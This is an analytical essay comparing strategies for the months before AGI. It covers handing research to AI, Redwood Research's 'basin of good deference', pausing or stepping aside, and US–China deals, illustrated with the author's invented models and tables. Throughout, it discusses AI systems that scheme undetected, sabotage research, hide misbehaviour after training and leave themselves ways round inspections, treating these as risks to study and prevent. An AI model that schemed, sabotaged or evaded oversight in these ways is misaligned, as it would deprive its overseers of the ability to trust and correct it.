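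Karnofsky's earlier *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* gives no fixed order for tasks. He describes four kinds of useful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He chose them because slight progress on any one of them helps, and more progress helps more, even if people neglect the other three. He thinks humanity has some chance of avoiding an AI takeover by default, so not every step of one plan has to succeed, and most people can choose the work that suits them best.

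If the careful company had a lead of several months, Karnofsky would use its first roughly human-level systems for huge amounts of automated alignment research and for threat assessment, which means finding out how dangerous AI is and demonstrating it. If the alignment research proved infeasible, the demonstrations could still persuade others to be careful. Greenblatt and Larsen also recommend demonstrations, but Karnofsky treats them as the main fallback if the alignment research fails.

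Karnofsky also points out that alignment research will be easier to automate in areas where people have already done a lot of work. A company with a lead of a few months should therefore probably start its AI on research programmes that already have good methods and tests, even if a newer idea looks more promising, because its researchers won't have time to develop that idea first.

He is more optimistic about security than many of his colleagues. A thief who copied a model's weights might still have to rebuild the software and working methods around them. If imperfect defences make each theft take months, that delay could be as long as the lead.

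Karnofsky's argument for helping a careful company get ahead depends on that company staying careful. He admits that there is no failsafe way to judge a company's leaders, because until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, they can always argue that they must move fast now to do good later. He also discloses that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

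The three plans differ partly in when they start. Standards that governments can copy and enforce take years to develop, so a developer that first considers them when its AGI is ready gets little from that part of the playbook. Most of Hobbhahn's first layer also belongs to the years before the window opens. For the months inside the window, all three plans rank safety research first or joint first, and they differ mainly on how much effort to put into changing what other people do.

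### Running dangerous systems on the way

To pause late, the company must first use increasingly dangerous systems. Greenblatt and Larsen admit that this probably involves a substantial risk of takeover. Critics of the whole approach think any AI able to do the hard parts of safety research will already be too dangerous to trust with it. If the critics are right, there is no good place to pause, and the developer should stop well before the second phase.

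Neither side can prove its case yet. An AI might be an excellent researcher and still be unable to escape its supervisors, particularly if its abilities are uneven. But a developer that pauses later has to be right about this for every system it uses before then, whereas one that pauses early has to be right only about weaker systems.

The company could also miss the right moment for handoff. Nobody has measured minimum handoff capability, and Larsen's range for it covers a factor of 20. If research is moving at ten times its usual speed and the company recognises the threshold a month late, it will have overshot by ten months of ordinary progress. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to raise capability past the important thresholds too quickly and then keep humans nominally in charge for too long, until the AI systems are making the decisions because people can no longer follow events.

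A company could decide in advance at what capability level it will stop, and set that level somewhat low. If it stops too early, it loses some research speed, but it can start again a few weeks later if its systems are still too weak. It can't as easily undo what a dangerous system did before anyone noticed that the company had passed that level.

### Will the leader really stop?

The plan requires leaders to stop when stopping is hardest. Their AI can now do the work of their whole research staff, it may be worth more than everything the company has sold so far, and a rival is a few months behind. The same executives will have spent the second phase telling employees and investors to move quickly so that they would have a lead to use when they stopped.

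Greenblatt and Larsen avoid the problem by openly assuming a responsible leader. They also consider a more radical version, which they call self-immolation, where the company stops improving its AI for good, lets others overtake it, and gives its safety research to whoever eventually carries out a handoff. This would free all its resources for safety and show governments that it really is worried. But the overtaking company might not use the research, and chief executives are very unlikely to agree to fall behind. Greenblatt and Larsen still think it quite plausible that people will one day see self-immolation as the obviously right choice.

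An early pause is easier for a company because it gives up a less valuable system, but harder to justify to the board because there is less evidence of danger. A company that wants to be able to stop should therefore agree on the conditions for stopping before it knows how profitable the system will be, though the people who made the agreement can usually change it.

### What is an extra month worth?

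If alignment is easy, the company will have finished before the extra month begins. If alignment is extremely hard, a month will hardly make a difference. The curve from the first section can show this with three values of λ. Suppose that AI makes safety research five times as fast, so that each month of the pause counts as five:

| Length of the pause | Hard (λ = 0.05 a year) | Medium (λ = 0.5) | Easy (λ = 5) |
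| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 3 months | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 6 months | 12% | 71% | Almost 100% |
| 12 months | 22% | 92% | Almost 100% |

After three months, a fourth month adds about 2 percentage points in the hard case, 10 in the medium case and 0.2 in the easy case. An extra month adds the most when λ equals one divided by the years of work done so far. Three months at five times the usual speed amount to 1.25 years of work, so a fourth month adds the most when λ is 0.8 per year.

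A developer in the easy column should hand off soon, since further delay mostly gives the rival time to deploy. In the hard column, the extra months help little, but hurrying doesn't help either. If a rival's deployment has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, as in the earlier examples, and the developer's own system has a 94% chance of being misaligned, the developer's handoff is the greater danger. Self-immolation is then much easier to defend. But the developer doesn't know which column it is in, and a company that wants to go ahead will be tempted to assume it is in the easy column.

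Published estimates by people who work on the problem are informal and vary widely. In one online exchange, a sceptic put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it much. He argued that safety researchers learn by building AI and using it in the real world, which a pause would interrupt. A researcher replied that very fast progress would interrupt this learning too, because people would have only a few months with AI systems capable of taking over safety work before they had to rely on them. The pause he had in mind would stop only increases in general capability, so people could keep using the systems and learning from them.

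This researcher estimated that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. Without the pause, he expected a few months of work, with perhaps 7% of the effort going into alignment. With it, he expected two years at perhaps 70%. Both the time and the share would be ten times larger, giving about 100 times as much alignment work. If this hundredfold increase halves the risk and each doubling of the work helps by the same proportion, one doubling lowers the risk by only about 10%. Extending a three-month pause to six months would then lower his estimated 30% risk of takeover to about 27%, or one percentage point for each extra month.

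That figure is a crude reading of a rough guess, but it is far below the 25 points that the same three months add in the medium column of the table. The difference affects which tasks should come first. If an extra month of safety work lowers the risk by ten points, a company with half a year should spend nearly all of it on safety research. If it lowers the risk by one point, the company should look much harder for ways to gain more than a few extra months.

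Other guesses depend more on how well people use the time. One participant in another discussion thought that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well at the right moment, could reduce takeover risk from 50% to 5%. A supporter of Plan A was trying to survey researchers he respected on how the chance of success rises with the years of lead spent. He expected large gains between no lead and a lead of years or decades. Plan C's lead of a few months is at the very bottom of that range.

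Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on AI 2040, thinks alignment is probably solvable, "but not in three months", and does not expect anyone to solve it in time, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Plan A allows for this by letting the pause continue until alignment is solved, while under Plan C a rival ends the pause. On Kokotajlo's view, a company with a three-month lead should therefore do enough safety research to make its AI usable for buying time, and then put buying time ahead of everything else.

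## What can be done when the lead is only weeks, or gone?

The plans in the previous section all need months for people to study a system before they rely on it. A company whose rival is three weeks behind, or has already caught up, doesn't have that time. It can hand control to its AI earlier than it would like, or it can stop and let the rival pull ahead. A safety team that doesn't make that decision still has to choose how to use its few weeks.

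### Why hand over early?

One argument for an early handoff is that people work slowly. Suppose a rival is three months from building AI that rapidly improves itself, and that preparing for this safely would take human researchers 25 years. The work would then have to go 100 times as fast as usual. One informal guess is that AI might speed it up about tenfold if people keep checking the important results, which would produce only two and a half years of progress before the deadline. AI systems that don't wait for people might complete all 25 years of work, since there could be 100,000 of them, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human.

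Nobody knows the real numbers, but human checking will limit the pace at some point. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is mostly about companies that reach this point in a hurry. It recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum capability needed for handoff. The author thinks this is probably the best strategy left for a company that is badly rushed and can't get more time, but warns that it carries "huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be far better.

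Waiting for a smarter system could be riskier, because Redwood Research expects smarter systems to be harder to align. They are more likely to scheme without anyone noticing, and harder for people to oversee on any given task. A weaker system also does less damage if someone steals it, and the company can keep it under control for longer while the company and the system prepare the handoff together.

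Waiting for a smarter, faster AI may save little time, because the human preparation is the slow part, and an AI no cleverer than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as they do. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handoff, and the AI then has to do work that would take people 20 months. The whole process would take four months with an AI that works at 20 times human speed, and just over three with one that works at 500 times. If the first system turns out to be too slow, it can work out whether to build a faster one, and it can give the question far more thought than humans could in the same time.

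This plan needs a system that is good enough to run things but not yet far beyond human ability, and such a system may never exist. A handoff may require AI that learns from scarce data as efficiently as top experts. Such an AI could also train on much more material than anyone sees in a lifetime, and might become vastly superhuman within a month. Redwood Research guesses that a handoff doesn't require this kind of learning, but is not confident, and says the possibility makes handoff much less attractive relative to other options.

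### The basin of good deference

A company with a lead of only a few weeks will not produce a perfectly aligned AI, so it has to hope that an imperfect one will make its successors better. Redwood Research says that an AI is in the "basin of good deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that the systems it builds have more of these qualities, without causing a catastrophe along the way. An AI that starts out good enough would lead to better and better ones, just as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

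The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A sufficiently corrigible AI would help its developers make it more corrigible. Wisdom and competence matter too, because an obedient AI with poor judgement might build a much stronger successor before it knew how to align one.

An invented equation shows how much could depend on the start. Let d be the share of important decisions that one generation of AI gets badly wrong, and suppose that the next generation's share is

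d²/0.1.

The edge of the basin is at 10%. Below it, each AI makes fewer errors than the one before, and above it, each makes more. If the first AI gets 8% wrong, its successors get 6.4%, 4.1%, 1.7% and 0.3% wrong. If the first gets 12% wrong, the next three get 14%, 21% and 43% wrong. People testing in a hurry could easily mistake a 12% system for an 8% one.

The main objection is that real AI systems may have no such basin. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like it exists, but bases this on argument and concedes that nobody knows exactly how the basin works or how easy it is to get into. Without one, a company could still let its AI do many jobs, but it couldn't safely let each generation build the next. It would need an alternative, such as a pause lasting decades, which is hardly feasible with a rival three weeks behind. Redwood thinks it more likely that the basin exists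 but is very hard to reach.

Staying in the basin also takes work. The post calls this work a tax, and measures it against the effort spent on making the AI more capable. The tax could be almost nothing, or ten times the capability effort. Suppose that an AI needs R weeks of full-speed research to become capable enough to deal with outside risk. If it pays a tax of x and has no extra computing power, it needs R(1 + x) weeks. A rival that starts L weeks later and pays no tax will get there first unless

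x ≤ L/R.

A company with a four-week lead and eight weeks of capability research to do can spend up to 50% more time on safety before its lead runs out. If safety took ten times as much work as capabilities, the company would need a lead of 80 weeks. The AI systems could loosen this limit by persuading governments to act or by giving rivals better safety methods, so a short lead at handoff can sometimes be enough. Redwood Research also mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries, which would bring back most of the dangers of a decisive act.

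### How should the company divide its last weeks?

Each week people spend preparing the handoff leaves the AI systems one week less afterwards. The best-known guess about how much time they will need comes from Redwood Research, which thinks that, given a good start, they have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month.

The question mark is in the original. "A good start" requires that the AI isn't scheming, and that its judgement on safety and strategy is roughly as good as that of the best human experts and stays that good through the equivalent of decades of work. The post mostly treats scheming as a separate problem that the company has already handled, yet it attributes most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead to scheming. If a company has a 50% chance of a good start, its chance of success is about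 45%.

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two periods compete. The company has L weeks and spends p of them on preparation, which leads to a good start with probability

1 − e^(−0.15p).

This is roughly the first section's curve when AI makes safety research 16 times as fast. After a good start, the AI systems succeed with probability

1 − e^(−0.576(L − p)),

which reaches 90% after four weeks, to match the guess above. Both have to go well, so the chance of success is the product of the two. The best splits into whole weeks are:

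| Lead | Preparation | Left for the AI | Chance of a good start | Chance the AI then succeeds | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 26% | 68% | 18% |
| 8 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 weeks | 53% | 82% | 43% |
| 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 24 weeks | 17 weeks | 7 weeks | 92% | 98% | 91% |

Most of any extra time goes to preparation. If the AI could reach 90% in one week instead of four, the best split of a 12-week lead would be ten weeks of preparation and two for the AI. Redwood Research likewise recommends spending most of the lead before the handoff and keeping some for the AI. But it expects that nobody will know how much time the AI needs, so the company will have to guess from the evidence it has then.

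The top row of the table is a good argument against a very late rush. Even if the company spent all four weeks on preparation, its chance of a good start would be only 45%. In the earlier examples, a rival's deployment had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and so a 60% chance of avoiding one. On these figures, the company should let the rival go ahead if its own lead is four or eight weeks. The handoff becomes slightly better at 12 weeks.

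A company that expects its rival to do worse will disagree. Redwood Research notes that a handoff that is unlikely to go well may still be better than whatever the next developer would do. With little enough time, it could even make sense to hand over to an AI that is probably scheming, as a last gamble. That conclusion depends on the company's own opinion of its competitor. If an early handoff fails, the company also loses the chance to benefit from later luck, such as the rival running into technical trouble or a government stepping in.

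### Can anyone check the work?

The most important tasks in a handoff, such as deciding when to build a stronger AI, are the ones people are worst at checking. Critics ask how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train a system that can. For example, if a foundation runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong, and its judges always pick the most reassuring essay, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to reassure them.

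One reply is that developers can train the AI to revise its opinions the way careful people do when they see new evidence, instead of training it on their own conclusions, and then let it think for much longer than people could. This works only if the AI's good habits on questions people can judge carry over to questions they can't.

Those habits may not carry over even if the AI is sincere. A sincerely kind and conscientious musician suddenly put in charge of a national economy might still ruin it. An AI that has behaved well as a research assistant could make similar mistakes when it has to design its own successor.

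Redwood Research would rely mainly on tests of behaviour. The AI company first has to deal with anything that could make the tests misleading, such as scheming by the AI or tampering by outsiders. It then builds the tests and improves the AI until it does well on them, taking care not to train it merely to pass. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap suggests tests in which people know the answer and the AI does not. For example, researchers could give an AI only the knowledge available in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight.

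Tests like this are much smaller than a real handoff, after which up to hundreds of thousands of AI copies might work together for months. Some of their decisions would be too dangerous to rehearse. Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if a company has to do it all in a few months. A company with a few weeks would have to skip much of it.

Human experts also disagree about what to do, which suggests that good judgement on these questions is rare. According to the post, however, several well-known researchers who disagree strongly would probably all have good enough judgement, and poorer judgement within this range might only make the work about five times slower. That would be tolerable with years to spare, but an AI that needs a month and has only a month would finish four months after the rival arrives if it worked five times slower.

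A company can reduce the risk by handing over one kind of task at a time. People might keep making the strategic decisions, for as long as they can keep up, while the AI runs the safety research.

### Handing over without deciding to

An employee who has to approve 10,000 AI research tasks in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, even if each took an AI agent four hours. She wouldn't notice if the agents were sabotaging the research. Her company would have effectively handed control of the research to the agents, even if its executives had never discussed doing so.

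Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to drift into a handoff in this way. Redwood Research suggests this could happen because handing over sounds scarier than training a more powerful model, so a company may keep putting off the handoff while it keeps training stronger models. The company may also deny that it is relying on its AI, and hand over only the work that makes money. It would then run most of the risk of a handoff without having prepared its AI for the hard, uncheckable work that could make the handoff succeed.

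Executives may not want a well-prepared AI. An honest system with good judgement might tell the staff that their company has been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train the honesty out of it. It might also recommend slowing down, and the executives might order it to continue at nearly full speed. Redwood Research imagines leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

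Greenblatt and Larsen recommend measuring the important capability thresholds, watching closely for when the company crosses one, and then handing over on purpose if that is better than the alternatives. This would at least force a decision, but the same executives would be making it, with a rival a few weeks away.

### Letting the rival pass

The alternative is self-immolation, in which the company stops and gives its safety research to whoever overtakes it. The company gives up less this way when its lead is short, since a company that is two weeks ahead would soon have lost its lead anyway.

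How much the company's research helps depends on whether the rival uses it. Suppose the rival's deployment has a 40% risk of catastrophe, and the company's methods would halve it. The risk falls to 30% if there is a 50% chance that the rival adopts them, but only to 38% if the chance is 10%.

The rival's decision will probably depend on how much time and resources adoption would take. The roadmap predicts that competitors will adopt alignment methods that require little of either, but will ignore more demanding ones if they are racing hard. A company about to take the lead may be reluctant to accept even a week's delay, so it is more likely to use a finished test or a working monitor than a research programme it would have to complete itself.

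There are good reasons to doubt that rivals would accept the help, but the roadmap warns against believing this too easily. A company that wants to keep its lead has a motive to say that nobody else would use its safety work. The doubt is more convincing if the company has offered its methods to rivals and been turned down.

The effect of stopping also depends on which company takes the lead next. The world loses little if that company is also careful, but if it is reckless, the company that stopped has given up its chance to contain the new leader. This is why Karnofsky didn't want cautious developers to withdraw. Stopping also removes only one company from the race. The new leader may have a rival two weeks behind it too, and face the same choice with less willingness to stop.

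### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised something similar long before it had a system worth giving up. Its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to the blogger Simon Willison (2026), expresses concern that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

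This is a narrower promise than self-immolation. It applies only if someone else is about to build AGI first, so a company that believes it is ahead never has to keep it. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the other project was careful enough, and the Charter doesn't explain whom to assist if several companies are equally close.

The best part of the promise is how early it would take effect. Two years would be enough to transfer staff, repeat important experiments and build OpenAI's safety methods into the other project's training. With two weeks' notice, OpenAI could send little more than documents and code.

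OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the promise, and Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, listed it as a commitment that would survive along with the rest of the Charter. But Altman (2026) left it out of the five new principles he set out for the company in *Our principles*, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman came closest to repeating it when he wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles changed, but gave no reason for leaving this one out.

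That June, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. The Charter was still on its website in August, so the old promise remained posted alongside newer principles that don't include it.

OpenAI's later statements describe a different way to deal with rivals. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Altman as writing that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", although he accepted that OpenAI would move more slowly than it could. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for many companies to compete under shared safety standards, so that careful ones don't fall behind. The company adds that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

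Shared standards would be better than stepping aside if every serious competitor followed them, because no careful company would have to give up its place. But they do little for a company whose rival is two weeks away and hasn't agreed to them. The 2018 promise at least covered the case in which another careful project was about to win.

### If the company will not slow down

A small safety team, as in Greenblatt's Plan D, may have no influence over any of this. It can't do all the safety research and handoff preparation itself, so it should probably start with the work the company has no commercial reason to do.

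Redwood Research expects companies to work hard on making AI follow instructions in short, checkable tasks, because failures there cost them money. Companies have much less reason to look for scheming, because a scheming AI that is waiting for its chance seems just as good to customers as an honest one, and possibly better. Good judgement on questions that give little feedback is also hard to sell. The team can therefore leave ordinary reliability to the product staff and concentrate on detecting and preventing scheming and improving the AI's judgement.

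The team should work on improving the AI's judgement and eliminating scheming at the same time, even though scheming could make its tests of judgement worthless. The AI may turn out not to be scheming, and some of what the team learns about improving its judgement may be useful either way. If the AI clearly is scheming, the team should put less effort into those tests and more into eliminating the scheming, and possibly into better control.

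Better judgement would also let the company hand over to a less generally capable system, which is less likely to scheme successfully. Redwood Research suggests building training tasks for these skills and, if necessary, recruiting experts at the last minute to produce data. Making the AI more useful in general is a worse use of effort because it would probably also speed up the race.

If the team catches the AI misbehaving and trains the behaviour away, the AI may only learn to hide it, and the team would lose a warning sign. The roadmap accepts such training only in a desperate rush, when the company is going to deploy the system anyway. It also mentions a bigger gamble, in which the team gives up early on controlling the AI, hopes it isn't scheming and spends the time saved on the handoff. This could be reasonable if scheming seems fairly unlikely and there would otherwise be almost no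 time to prepare, but if the AI is scheming, nothing else will stop it.

If the tests suggest that a handoff would be worse than the alternatives, the most valuable thing the team can do may be to explain the danger in terms that executives and governments can understand. This doesn't need much computing power, but the team should start early.

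## Can the window be made longer?

Safety research makes better use of the window but doesn't delay rivals' deployment. To gain time, a developer has to slow rivals down, make their systems less dangerous, or get governments to hold everyone back. In the small model from the third section, taking one of these steps first was worthwhile only if it was quick, fairly safe and quite effective, but few of the real proposals are quick.

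### What could an AGI do to gain time?

Governments that distrust each other will hold back only if each can check what the other is doing. An AGI could design equipment that shows whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one, and then test whether the equipment can be fooled. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports an estimate that such equipment is one to two years away, so a company with a six-month lead wouldn't have time to develop it from scratch. At least two governments would have to install it. A misaligned AGI might leave itself a way round the inspections, so engineers from each country would need to check the design.

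Demonstrations are faster, since a company could show officials within days what its system can do, or how it misbehaves when nobody seems to be watching. But officials may suspect a sales pitch, and outside experts can't vouch for a claim without access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, prepared a public report on the risk of losing control of AI at four leading companies. One of its researchers writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to work out its questions in advance, that lawyers and publicists went over the answers, and that for months only a few METR staff could discuss all the material. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

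Even a convincing demonstration may not change what anyone does. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI should decide now which events would make them open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes the idea but notes that people have crossed earlier red lines with almost no hesitation. Rivals also learn from a demonstration what is possible, which may encourage them to copy it.

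Better security protects a lead but doesn't lengthen it. The company can do much of the work without outside help, and an AGI might fix software weaknesses in days, but hardware would take longer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that essential infrastructure takes years to build and that nobody can rework a chip design overnight. Strict security also slows the company's own researchers, which shortens its lead.

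Giving safety methods to rivals makes their deployment less dangerous, though it doesn't delay it. The company can send the methods in minutes, but the rival must be willing to spend time applying them. A method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful, and so speed the rival up. There may not be many methods to give away, because a company has little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors will get for free. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the plan's authors, suggests encouraging this research with subsidies, or with patents that would let the inventor deploy a more capable model for a while.

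Finally, a country could use AGI to become so strong that rivals can't catch up or don't dare to try. Building new weapons and chip factories requires a government and usually takes years, and of all these tasks it is the most likely to start a war. The country with the best AI also might not win such a contest. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that China already leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots, mid-range drones and power plants.

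### The deal in AI 2040

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. It fills in the cooperative situation that Greenblatt had already named Plan A. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if the United States and China make a deal, and in 2030 if they don't. *AI 2040* recommends the deal but doesn't predict it. It assumes that American leaders choose wisely, while China and everyone else follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

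The deal begins with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can track new chips. Customer records and data centres' enormous power consumption reveal most existing chips, and the authors think the two governments could find 98.5% of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Kokotajlo's team expects the first monitoring hardware to cost several billion dollars, and to add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

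In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the whole world first stops training new models while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", where AI companies publish their training code and algorithms but keep their models' weights and their customers' data secret. A country that dislikes what it sees another doing can press for a ban.

Publishing research also helps anyone who cheats. The post by one of the plan's authors estimates that a hidden project could use 38% of the open projects' progress, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. But publishing would also let the outside world see about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with almost nothing under the strictest secrecy.

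The plan also changes the order in which AI takes on tasks. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies should automate other people's jobs first and their own last, but are doing the opposite. In the scenario, publicly released systems are meant to be bad at AI research. Both countries raise the permitted capability level together in the early 2030s, then stop in the middle of the decade, when AI matches the best human experts. Up to billions of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI from other companies and countries monitors them. Around 2040, people let AI veto uses of power such as launching nuclear weapons, once they are very confident the systems are aligned.

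How people use those years matters at least as much as how many they get. The same author gives the world a 95% chance of a great future if it follows the plan well for ten years. The estimate drops to 50% for a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, with no exception for safety research, and to 20% for no slowdown at all. These are one person's guesses, and the 95% depends on the strong assumption that the deal is carried out well.

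Another of the plan's authors gives a slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before the two countries let them lapse. Fear of collapse is the main reason the plan does not call for going more slowly.

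They also worry about the chips that inspectors don't find. By their calculations, a country that hid 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The published scenario, as quoted by a reader on the AI Futures Project's site, puts the chance that a covert project wins below 10%. The post on the plan's surprises puts it at about 20%, but that figure includes cases in which the project only gets far enough to force the other side to act. The reader objected that China could gain even if its hidden project failed, because signing the deal would slow the United States.

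### What happens to the lead if the deal collapses?

Plan A includes building more chips during the slowdown, partly because inspectors can guard a data centre, whereas any hidden project can use a published algorithm. More computing power also lets companies choose safer but less efficient methods, such as making AI reason in readable text. But if the deal fails, everyone starts racing again with far more chips than before.

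Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out how much faster that race would be. On the plan's figures, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor of C, the speed-up is

5^(log₁₀ C),

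or 25 times in 2033 and 625 times in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. A company three weeks ahead in 2033 could finish before its nearest rival had started. Its people would have almost no time to check one task before going on to the next.

The American lead would also have shrunk. Forethought cites figures in which the United States has ten times China's computing power before the deal and less than twice China's in 2040. Chinese companies would have caught up on algorithms too, since everyone had to publish them.

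One proposed way to make the window longer is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them an encrypted message, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose these data centres and fall back on stores of older chips, divided roughly as they were before the deal. That would restore the American advantage in chips but not in algorithms.

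Forethought doubts that either government would go through with it. The injured side would have to detect the cheating and respond almost at once, perhaps before it was sure what had happened, because a delay of even a few days could be fatal. Fear of retaliation, which stops a country from starting a nuclear war, would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because it would lose its own data centres too. It might also have to give up its chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy, because the other side could otherwise rebuild.

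One possible fix is to let highly reliable AI order the destruction without asking anyone. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI the power to start what might look like a war. A false alarm would be hard to rule out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that radar can show that missiles are in the air, whereas the warning of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts who disagree.

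Forethought leans towards freezing the number of chips at first and improving AI slowly through better algorithms. If this went badly, governments could still build more chips, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Forethought isn't sure this approach is safer, because better algorithms may be harder to align and easier to steal. It still supports the basic idea of a negotiated slowdown.

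### Would either government sign?

Plan A puts the chance that anything like it happens at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* explains why the bargaining is so hard. China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

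China may not think it needs a deal. The scenario assumes China will see that it is falling behind, but its leaders may not believe an eight-month gap in AI could decide everything. One of the plan's authors conceded this in a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, and added that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement.

The essay's strongest criticism is that Plan A doesn't say how countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think the method is dangerous but Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until China agrees to a ban. A government about to expose much of its economy to a rival would first want to know how disputes would be settled. The plan's author replied that better designs were welcome, and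 that transparency with improvised negotiations would still be better than no deal. That may be true, but it gives neither government much reason to sign.

Slow regulators could weaken the agreement even if no one breaks it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an American agency with 200 staff investigating a suspicious Indian training method while also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time the agency acts, other companies have copied the method. The reader expected such oversight to slow algorithmic progress by no more than half. The plan gives similar examples of how the deal could fail, in which the monitoring mostly works but people approve risky systems anyway.

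Critics also fear surveillance, because nearly all AI would run in data centres that governments could monitor. Proponents say the plan would still work if companies left a much larger share of people's AI queries unrecorded. They argue the danger would be greater if only a few companies or governments controlled advanced AI.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This first step needs only one government, so it could come much sooner than a treaty. But it would gain time only to the extent that China really is copying American work.

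### A prohibition that could last decades

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders had doubted that anyone should attempt alignment soon, has drafted a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the world to stop before it builds AGI that could automate AI research, and to stay stopped for decades if necessary. Both proposals put the United States and China in charge and rely on inspecting chips, but they differ in most other ways:

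| | Plan A | The prohibition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training new models | Allowed up to a limit that both countries raise together | Banned above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations; needs approval above 10²² |
| Research on algorithms | Public, with bans negotiated case by case | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence or undermines inspections |
| Chips | Many more, in places the rival can destroy | Any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a monitored facility |
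| Help from AI | Systems as good as the best human experts work on alignment | Roughly today's systems, plus specialised ones such as self-driving cars |
| End | Around 2040, if alignment is solved | After alignment research has succeeded for years and other dangers are under control |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low, since DeepSeek used about four times as many to train R1. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text, calls its own numbers best guesses that need more study.

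The ban on research is more controversial, but without it a limit on training would soon have little effect. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), and anyone could train it without approval. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of ordinary progress by itself.

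Scher and colleagues also estimate how much time smaller agreements would add. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not make others join, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Only a worldwide halt could last for decades, but it would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI.

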